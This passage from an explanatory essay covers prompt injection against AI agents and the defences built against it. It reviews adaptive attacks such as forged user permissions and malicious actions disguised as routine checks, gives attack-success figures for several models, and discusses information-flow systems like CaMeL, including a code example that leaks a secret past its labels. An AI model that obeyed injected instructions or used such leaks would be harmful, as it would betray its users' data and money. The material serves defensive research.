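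Microsoft repaired the search function by allowing only a short list of harmless constructs in the filter. It also removed the copying function from the model's tools and restricted the folders that other code could copy files to. These repairs work whatever the attacker writes, for the same reason that prepared statements do. Python has a formal grammar, and a file path either lies inside a permitted folder or does not.

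Neither repair changes what an injected prompt can make the model request. Microsoft notes that in both cases the model worked as designed, which is to turn language into tool calls, and advises developers to treat every value the model can influence as attacker-controlled. In the repaired hotel finder, an injected sentence can still change Tokyo to Osaka, as the malicious ChatGPT app did. The filter would accept the change because Osaka is a valid city.

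### Defences inside the model

Developers have mostly tried to address the vulnerabilities that patches leave by making the model harder to manipulate. Early reports of success came from static tests, in which researchers try a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to the defence. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content for themselves, and others target prompt injection.

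"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks using automated attacks and an online contest with more than 500 participants. In the automated attacks, a program proposes several attack texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. Attackers had success rates near zero against most of the defences in the original evaluations, but in these tests most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

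Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded against these defenses as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For SecAlign, the training method that did badly on the paired emails, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

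Many of the winning texts did not look like attacks. One presented the malicious action as a routine check the system required before it could carry out the user's request. Repeating the request does not help against this, because a model that treats the check as real will perform the action in order to fulfill the request.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, a detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails someone's assistant usually gets no such feedback. So although the study shows that the defences offer no guarantee, it doesn't show how often they would fail in daily use.

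*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive program against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each response for leaks before delivering it, and no leaks got through in 15,000 attacks. Such code works only when somebody can define the leak in advance, as the testers could with the secrets they had embedded.

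### Results in 2026

Models have since become much better at resisting prompt injection. In their own tests, developers usually measure how often an attack succeeds on the first attempt and how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and 5 from the Japanese site TechFeed.

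| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Earlier benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Newer indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Newer indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

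On the earlier benchmark, attacks on rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time, but Claude models had become so good that the results were no longer informative. Anthropic replaced it with a benchmark developed with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, tools and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks chosen to work widely. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, a later model, as its most robust so far on this benchmark. In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder.

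OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for finding prompts that work. In August 2026, TechRepublic reported that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra, and 2.94% against another sister model, Luna. These are success rates per attempt in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that a real deployment will be breached.

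Outsiders also take part in this testing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew lessons from a large public competition in indirect injection. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the two governments' institutes.

The repeated attempts contain some information about where the weakness lies. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, then k attempts would succeed with probability

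1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts an attack success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate after a hundred was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios resisted the attacker however many attempts were made, while others failed quickly. For Opus 5, the formula predicts 3.0% after fifteen attempts, and the actual rate was 2.0%.

A drop from 4.7% to 0.2% would make the owner of one assistant much safer, though the two figures come from different benchmarks. The drop would matter less to an attacker who can write to a million assistants, because 2,000 of them would still comply at 0.2%, although most strangers' messages will be weaker than the benchmark's attacks. By comparison, a prepared statement protects the query that uses it against injection from every input.

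It is also unclear how well the low rates would hold up against an attacker who adapts to the particular model and task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested such an attacker on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model older than Opus 5. The attacker, another copy of Sonnet 4.6, had access to the assistant's standing instructions and rewrote its email after each failure. It had three independent runs of up to 15 rounds in each of 150 scenarios. The user had asked the assistant only to read, and an attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email, a milder harm than leaking invoices.

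The original emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases, and the adapted ones in 96.7%. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The attacker most often quoted an invented earlier message in which the user gave permission, and the assistant treated that permission as the user's own. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro, so an attacker can develop an email on one model and use it against another.

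### A theorem about wrappers

None of these tests can show that a better defence is impossible. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves an impossibility result for one kind of defence, a wrapper, which is a function D that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

Let X be the space of prompts, and let f(x) measure how badly the model behaves on prompt x. A prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The theorem assumes that X is connected, which means roughly that it is all in one piece, that f changes gradually across it, and that both safe and unsafe prompts exist. Then no wrapper can have all of these properties:

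- **Continuity:** similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** D(x) = x for every safe x.
- **Completeness:** f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

A one-dimensional case shows why. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. In general, a continuous wrapper must leave some prompt on the border of the safe region unchanged.

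That conclusion is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, because the prompt in question is exactly on the threshold, and no harm follows if the model politely refuses it. Bhatt and colleagues prove that some clearly unsafe prompts also get through, but only if f rises more steeply at the border than the wrapper can compensate for. GPT-5 Mini had no prompts above the threshold of 0.5 in their data, so the theorem does not apply to it in that case.

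Few real systems meet the assumptions. Text consists of separate symbols, so the space of actual prompts isn't connected. Bhatt and colleagues answer that a continuous surface can always fill the gaps between observed prompts, but the border point may then be in a gap, where no actual prompt exists. Most filters are also discontinuous, because they either pass a message or block it. In the example above, a wrapper that sends everything from 0.5 upwards to 0 is complete and leaves every safe prompt unchanged. In the experiments, too, a discontinuous wrapper that could move prompts far enough left no unsafe case.

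The result also has a version for finite sets, which does not require continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe, it must map two different prompts to the same result. This is hardly an obstacle, because a filter that replaces every attack with the same harmless text does exactly that. The model's input then contains no sign of the attack, so any logging has to happen before the replacement.

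Bhatt and colleagues list defences that the theorem does not rule out, including training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters, human review and systems that reject inputs. The theorem therefore rules out an idealised rewriter rather than the defences that companies use. It also assumes that each prompt has a fixed degree of danger, but the same email about the travel refund is harmless if the head of department approved the refund and harmful if not.

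### When the evidence is the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base an impossibility argument on this observation. Suppose everything the agent can observe (the email, the history, its memory and the results of any checks) is the same whether the approval is real or an attacker invented it. The agent must then pay the refund with the same probability p in both cases. It wrongly refuses a real approval with probability 1 − p and wrongly pays the attacker with probability p, so the two error rates add up to 1, whatever the agent's training.

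The argument does not require the space of prompts to be connected, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Whether such a pair exists depends on what the agent can check. For example, the agent might verify the sender's cryptographic signature, look up the approval in the company's records or ask the owner. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect claims that no available check covers to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

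The paper's most successful attack, an invented message from the user, can be distinguished from a real one by the system as a whole. The model confused the two, but the runtime has the information needed to separate words the user typed from words that arrived in an email. A monitor that kept a record of this could refuse to treat permission quoted in an email as the user's own. The travel refund is harder because a real approval may also arrive by email, and a record of where the words came from does not show whether they are true.

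## Tracking information flow around an untrusted model

A runtime that records where text came from can mark an email as untrusted, carry that mark to everything the agent derives from it, and block the results from triggering a payment. This technique, called information flow control, is the strongest argument for the view that mechanisms can deal with semantic-level exploits, because it works even if the model treats everything it reads as true.

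### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records integrity, with T for trusted data and U for data an outsider could have written. The other is the set of people who may read the data. As in the provenance tracking of Rajani and colleagues, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The restrictions on readers combine too, so only people who could read all the inputs may read the result. With ⊔ for this combination:

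T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A monitor checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** a call with real consequences may go ahead only if the agent chose it, and its arguments, on the basis of trusted data alone.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

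Suppose the invoices in the email assistant's mailbox have the readers {owner, bookkeeper}, and the stranger persuades the model to forward them to an outside address. The first rule blocks the call because the model chose it after reading untrusted mail, and the second blocks it because the stranger is not in the set of readers. Unlike Anderson's monitor, these rules depend on where the data came from.

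The second rule alone would only limit the damage. The stranger could still get the assistant to send the bookkeeper an insulting message, because the bookkeeper is allowed to read everything in it. The first rule alone would let the owner send the invoices to someone new by asking directly, which is probably what an owner wants.

A language model mixes all its input, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a given output, so the output must carry the labels of all the input. If the assistant reads ten emails, each readable only by its sender and the owner, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted and readable only by the owner. It can't send even a harmless reply to one of the senders. Labels accumulate in this way until they forbid almost everything, a problem called label explosion.

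Costa and colleagues tested the checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. The checks reduced the share of tasks that a basic agent using GPT-4o completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

More precise labels would help. One method identifies the messages that influence an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. But *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing tracking methods slow agents down considerably when they run a model several times or replace data with variables.

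### Planning before reading

Another way to limit label explosion is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Simon Willison proposed doing this in 2023 using two models. A quarantined model with no tools processes the untrusted text. The privileged model, which can use tools, never receives that text and refers to the quarantined model's results only by name.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this design. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the notes of their last meeting. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent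 then sends the document there even though nobody changed the plan.

DeepMind's own system, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, combines the two models with labels. If a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the email.
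2. An interpreter built for the purpose runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable, with labels for its source and permitted readers.
3. The program calls the quarantined model to extract the address. The answer must have the requested type, here an email address, and it inherits the email's labels.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels. If the policy does not accept the address, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user.

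The program might look like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = quarantined("Extract Bob's address", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="See you at the meeting tomorrow.")
```

Since each variable has its own labels, the text of the reminder remains trusted although the address is not.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part of this protection control-flow integrity, after the rule for conventional programs. The agent's tool calls must follow a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of an `if` the interpreter takes, but cannot add a branch. This rule avoids the hard problem of deciding which instructions in data an agent should follow, because the planner never reads them.

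### Three versions of the email attack

When the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, the privileged model writes a program that reads the inbox, has the quarantined model summarise it, and displays the result. The stranger's instruction to forward all invoices reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows it, it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as the summary. The program contains no call that sends mail, so the invoices are not forwarded.

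An owner could get the same protection by withholding the mail tool, but would have to restore it whenever there was mail to send. CaMeL in effect grants or withholds the tool for each request.

Now suppose the stranger writes that the summary should leave out the bank's fraud warning. The quarantined model reads all the mail in one call, so the stranger's sentence can change what it writes about the bank. Every step still follows the plan, and no data goes anywhere it shouldn't. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own system, where an email could make the summary empty. A policy could require trusted text, but it would forbid any summaries of strangers' mail.

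A better program would summarise each message in a separate call, so that the stranger could spoil only the summary of their own message. That would protect the fraud warning, but it wouldn't make the stranger's message true. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that a summary might repeat a hidden instruction as a system notice, and the reader might then forward the file by hand. They suggest scanning the output for suspicious phrases, but that brings back the kind of learned filter that adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten.

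In the last version, the owner asks the assistant to pay the invoice that the printing firm emailed today, so the program has to read the account number from the email. The stranger sends an invoice in the firm's name with a different account number, and the quarantined model extracts that number correctly. The plan matches the owner's request, but without a policy to stop the payment, the money goes to the stranger.

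A policy that accepts only trusted account numbers would stop this payment or refer it to the owner. But the real invoice also came by email and has the same labels, so the policy would stop that payment too. If the owner has paid the firm before, the program can take the number from the owner's records instead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a cryptographic signature could also justify a less restrictive label. If the supplier is new and the invoice has no signature, the program can't use the labels to tell the real invoice from the forged one.

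### Letting the planner look

CaMeL's fixed plan works poorly when the right action depends on a message's contents. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data with more restrictive labels than the conversation has so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model may open the variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the data's labels, and the monitor may block later calls.

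For example, the owner might ask the system to create a calendar entry if any of the latest emails proposes a meeting. The planner has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. If it is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants, which go to the calendar without the planner seeing them. A policy can accept the yes-or-no answer because one bit is too small to contain an instruction.

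FIDES includes this option, though Costa and colleagues left it out of their tests. The option limits how much information an attacker can send, but not how much depends on that information. If the question is whether the head of department has approved a travel refund, one false bit is enough to release the payment.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking its program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a finite-state machine, and a model checker then searches every possible path through the machine for one that breaks a rule. For example, a rule might require the recipient of every direct message to be trusted, and the checker would then reject a plan that takes the address from an email. The planner receives the offending path and tries again. Rules can also cover a whole run, such as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate every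 security incident it opens. CaMeL's own policies cannot naturally express such a rule because they examine one call at a time.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a secondary agent use tools even after reading untrusted data, as long as each call satisfies the flow rules.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA, whose planner is given the labels and policies so it can look for a way to do the task that the monitor will allow. They also object to how researchers usually measure the drawbacks of such systems. Commercial agents ask a person before many consequential actions, so a fair test should count the tasks an agent can complete without asking. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asks before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without help. Labels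 and checks alone raised this to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1% and PRUDENTIA to 59.1%.

This seems the right comparison for an owner who would otherwise approve each action by hand. But if the owner currently lets the agent act without approval, the restrictions still prevent the agent from doing a lot of useful work.

### What the protection costs

Other researchers have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, whose full version has 97 user tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. The paper's own system completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced attack success from 28.3% to 0.4% and task completion from 87.0% to 40.4%.

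In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the banking tasks with and without CaMeL's policies. They compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent they built in a small programming language that tracks labels. The table gives their results for GPT-5.2 beside the full-benchmark results.

| System | Tasks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in *SecureClaw* | All | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
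| CaMeL with policies, in *Kairos* | All | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL with policies, in Garby and colleagues | Banking | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| CaMeL without policies, in Garby and colleagues | Banking | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| Randori, in Garby and colleagues | Banking | 2 of 432 | 75.0% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with GPT-4o and policy checks completed between 41% and 59% of tasks, depending on the type of task. By their corrected count, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without checks and none against FIDES with checks.

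Part of the loss in task success arises because the planner must write code to process a tool's output before seeing it, so it needs an exact description of the format in advance. Stronger models handle this better. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a different benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

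The number of tasks lost to the policies may not shrink in the same way. In tests by Garby and colleagues, two quite different models each fell to 18 successes in 48 runs when CaMeL's policies were turned on. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports a similar fall on the Slack tasks, from 15 of 21 to 8, and observes that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Several AgentDojo tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a better planner cannot make such a file trusted.

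AgentDojo may also understate how much defenses reduce task completion. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require them to change their plans partway through. Its best defended agent completed 53.4% of the tasks while under attack, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo. This suggests that designs that fix the plan at the start will struggle with such tasks.

The near-zero attack rates on AgentDojo are also weak evidence of a guarantee. Garby and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the banking attacks need a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain, so planning before reading should defeat them without any labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues found no successful attack on GPT-5.5 in an adapted version of the benchmark, even with no defence.

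*The Same Zero* (2026) shows what such a score can hide. Its defence let through only 0.5% of the attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. But the code that checked where data was going looked for fields with singular names such as `recipient`, while AgentDojo's mail tool uses `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`.

### What exactly the systems guarantee

CaMeL is meant to ensure that every tool call belongs to a program written from trusted information and satisfies the policy for its arguments' labels. This assumes that the user's request, the tool descriptions, the labels and the interpreter are sound. CaMeL and FIDES also assume a trustworthy planner, so they treat only part of the AI as hostile. If the planner had harmful aims, control-flow integrity would hold the agent to a harmful plan, and only the policies could block it.

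Control-flow integrity can hold without restricting an attacker, even when the planner is honest. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a loop with a case for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which tool was called. Every call was in the program, as control-flow integrity requires, but with the policies off the attacker could choose whichever tool was useful.

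Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy for the tracking method behind FIDES. Let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the agent's data that agree on everything public, written d₁ =ʟ d₂. Suppose a run starting from d₁ makes a series of tool calls with the combined effect g. Explicit secrecy then requires, for every such d₂:

g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂)

The same calls would therefore have left the same public data whatever the secrets were. But the secrets may still determine which calls the agent makes. If the agent orders from a supplier only when the owner's balance exceeds $10,000, the order contains no secret data, but the supplier can learn something about the balance. Noninterference, the stronger property proved for seL4, would rule this out. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly make a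 call with a public effect.

CaMeL does try to track secrets through such decisions, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. The following program, in the style of their example, tells an outsider whether a secret balance is above a limit:

```
rich = True
low = True
if balance > limit:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(to=outsider, body="yes")
```

If the program sent the email inside the first `if`, CaMeL would block it, because the decision to send it would depend on a secret. Here, a high balance turns `low` into a secret value, and the second `if` does not run. CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it, so `rich` remains public and the email goes out. With a low balance, no email goes out. An outside attacker would have trouble getting the planner to write such a program, but a planner with its own aims could write one.

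Other leaks bypass the labels. Tallam and Miller describe a loop that contacts a website a secret number of times, so the website's owner can learn the number by counting visits. Errors and timing can also leak secrets, as they can in a kernel. CaMeL retries failed programs from ordinary Python code that does not track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

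Randori closes several of these gaps. Its planner tests the program on invented data until it works, then runs it on the real data without needing a retry loop. Garby and colleagues also proved a form of noninterference for every program in their language and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. This form applies to the probabilities of what an observer sees, but it allows the observer to learn something from whether the program finishes. If the program contains no deliberate exceptions, the guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the planner, because the checks are in the trusted tools. It still depends on developers labelling the sources correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool.

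A guarantee for one agent may not hold for a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies: one that queried a database, one that sent notifications, and an orchestrator that gave the others their tasks. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator never read this instruction, but its program pasted the summary into the request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

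The remedy they tested resembles a prepared statement. An agent passes its instruction and data to another agent through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attack success averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

### Exceptions to the rules

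Flow rules for agents need exceptions, as the rules for Hardy's compiler did. Endorsement again lets untrusted data be treated as trusted for some purpose, and declassification releases secret data to someone who could not otherwise receive it.

In PRUDENTIA, the agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of data before opening it. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the user has to decide whether all ten are legitimate, and a stranger may have written one of them. The labels show that the email came from outside, but the user still has to judge what it says. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether to release private information depends too much on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each call.

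Randori's planner can write endorsements into its program before it reads any untrusted data. This prevents an attacker from manipulating the planner into adding an endorsement, but the planner must decide whether to trust a file it has not seen. Without endorsements, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

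Both successful attacks on Randori exploited an endorsement. The user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsements, Randori blocks the attack but also cannot pay the real bill. One of the two attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in DeepMind's original tests was the same case.

Garby and colleagues see a semantic limit of information flow control here, and say that the same attacks remained in four independent systems. That somewhat overstates the agreement, since only CaMeL and Randori failed on the payment. In the other shared "attack", the agent quotes a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark counts as a success for the attacker.

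The payment example alone supports their conclusion well enough. Both versions of the file have the same source and labels, and the user has asked the agent to act on whatever the file contains. To refuse only the forged request, the agent would need to know what the user owes and to whom.

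## Turning intentions into rules a machine can enforce

The owner who told the assistant to pay a bill wanted to pay a real debt, but labels could not distinguish the real bill from the forged one. The natural response is to write a better rule. Theorems about computation limit which rules a machine can enforce, though less severely than it may sound. The harder problem is usually writing a formal rule that matches what its author meant.

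### What a monitor can enforce

A reference monitor knows what a program has done so far and what it is about to do. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies such a mechanism can enforce if it can only stop the program. (This is Fred Schneider, not the Schneier who wrote about semantic attacks.) The policy has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program might have made.
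- If it rejects the beginning of a run, it also rejects every way the run could continue.
- If it rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, which in this technical sense means that some identifiable bad thing never happens. Let G be the set of acceptable runs, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. Then G is a safety property if, for every run σ outside G, there is an i such that

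σ[..i]τ ∉ G for every continuation τ

One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file. The second state has no valid transition for a send, so the monitor stops a program that attempts one. The same rule with "inbox" in place of "file" would prevent the theft of the invoices, whatever the stranger wrote.

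A monitor cannot guarantee that a seller delivers after a customer pays. It can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but the seller can still do nothing. It also can't precisely enforce a ban on information flow, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. This is why the noninterference theorem for seL4 compares two copies of the machine. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, and so may stop runs that leak nothing. Monitors can't enforce every safety property either. For example, a monitor can't ensure that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it can't stop time from passing.

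Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this analysis to agents, whose actions are often irreversible. Ray's example is also an email assistant, which must keep payments to each recipient under a daily cap, send nothing after the user revokes its access, and never email personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Ordinary code can check the cap and the revocation exactly. For the rule about personal information, Ray's theorem gives a guarantee only if something correctly determines whether a message contains it.

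Schneider's result therefore limits the form of a rule but assumes that its terms are already defined. The two-state monitor works only if "send" covers every way of sending, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. Claude Code's developers missed one of these ways when they let the agent run `ping` without approval.

### What Rice's theorem does not forbid

Rice's theorem seems to set a more serious limit, because it is often summarized as "no algorithm can decide any interesting semantic property of programs." More exactly, number all programs and let φₑ be the function that program e computes, which is undefined for any input on which the program runs forever. Let F be a set that contains some computable functions but not all of them. Then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every e, whether φₑ is in F.

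*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives the theorem in this form, with a short proof. Suppose an algorithm D could decide the question, and let a be a program whose function is in F and b a program whose function is not. A third program can apply D to its own code, then behave like b if D answers yes and like a if D answers no. D gives the wrong answer for this program, so no such D exists.

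Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that examines programs written by an AI. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026, when Pérez-Acle wrote. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program would have to settle all such questions.

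But a gatekeeper can reject some safe programs without weakening its guarantee for the ones it accepts, as Rust's compiler does. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can still work from a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, as long as it need not give a verdict on every program. A developer can also submit a proof that the program is safe, so that the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. For a simple prohibition, a monitor can block the forbidden action when the program attempts it. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases were atypical and came from adversarial constructions. An attacker could deliberately write such a program, but a cautious gatekeeper would refuse it.

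If a list of rules never allows an unacceptable program and takes n bits to write down, it also rejects some acceptable program of about n bits. Limiting how long programs can run makes every question about their behavior within that limit decidable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right needs nearly as much time as the limit allows.

The theorem also has little to do with meaning in natural language. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) defines a semantic property P as one on which two programs always agree if they compute the same function:

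φₑ ≃ φ_f ⇒ (P(e) ⇔ P(f))

"Makes only payments the owner wants" is not a property of the function a program computes. The same program can make payments that one owner wants and another does not, depending on what each of them owes. If a payment program accepts only a thousand possible inputs and always finishes, someone could run it on all of them and decide any question about its behaviour, but would still need to know which payments the owner wanted. Rice's theorem therefore supports neither the strong thesis nor the weak one.

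### The end-to-end argument

A classic argument from network design comes much closer to the weak thesis. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return wrong data, the software may make a mistake while copying, the network may lose part of the file, or either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these dangers. The program therefore has to check the copy itself by reading it back from the disk, computing a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and comparing it with the original's. With this check, a more reliable network saves time but does not make the result more correct.

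"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" argues that some functions need knowledge that only the applications at the ends of a connection have, so a lower layer cannot provide them completely. Programmers at MIT relied on a network that checked data on every hop between gateways, but not while a gateway copied it in its own memory. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

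A network can confirm that it delivered a message, but the sender usually wants to know whether the recipient acted on it. Similarly, when an email assistant sends invoices, the mail server can confirm that it delivered them but can't determine whether the assistant's owner wanted them sent.

The argument supports the weak thesis less well than this suggests. The file-transfer program can finish by using a checksum to test whether the copy matches the original. The owner has no such test for a summary, and would have to read the mail to discover that the bank's fraud warning is missing.

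It also matters who controls the endpoint. If the stranger's text controls the language model, moving a check from the kernel into the model gives the attacker control of the check. Saltzer and colleagues recognise a similar problem with encryption. They say an application should encrypt its own messages, since only it can manage its keys and check who sent what. But the network may also encrypt everything automatically, so that a misbehaving user or program cannot deliberately leak information to outsiders. They treat this as a separate requirement and say that neither kind of encryption fully meets both requirements.

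Their argument, which they describe as a guideline rather than an absolute rule, therefore leaves a role for the lower layers. For example, a kernel can block a summariser's network access even though it cannot judge the summary. This is consistent with the weak thesis but does not support the strong one.

### Translating a policy into logic

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why the semantic gap is especially wide for agents. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions from a list before anyone installs it. An agent gets its task from the user in ordinary language, and the task may change while the agent works. Ordinary systems also have layers between a user's request and the resulting action, each with its own terms for stating rules, whereas an agent turns a sentence directly into a tool call.

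*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore proposes translating policies from natural language into a formal language automatically, with some way to verify the result. Call the policy in words N and the formal one P. The translation is correct if, for every state s that the system can reach and every action a,

N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s

The paper calls this mutual entailment. The agent can't do useful work if P forbids something that N permits, and the monitor lets harm through if P permits something that N forbids. Nobody can compute the left side of the formula because N is ambiguous, so the paper divides the problem into three parts.

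Grounding means specifying what the words in a policy refer to. A policy may mention "sensitive" data and "trusted" sites without defining either, but P needs named conditions that a program can evaluate for each of the agent's possible actions. Until someone supplies these conditions, the question of whether P matches N has no definite answer.

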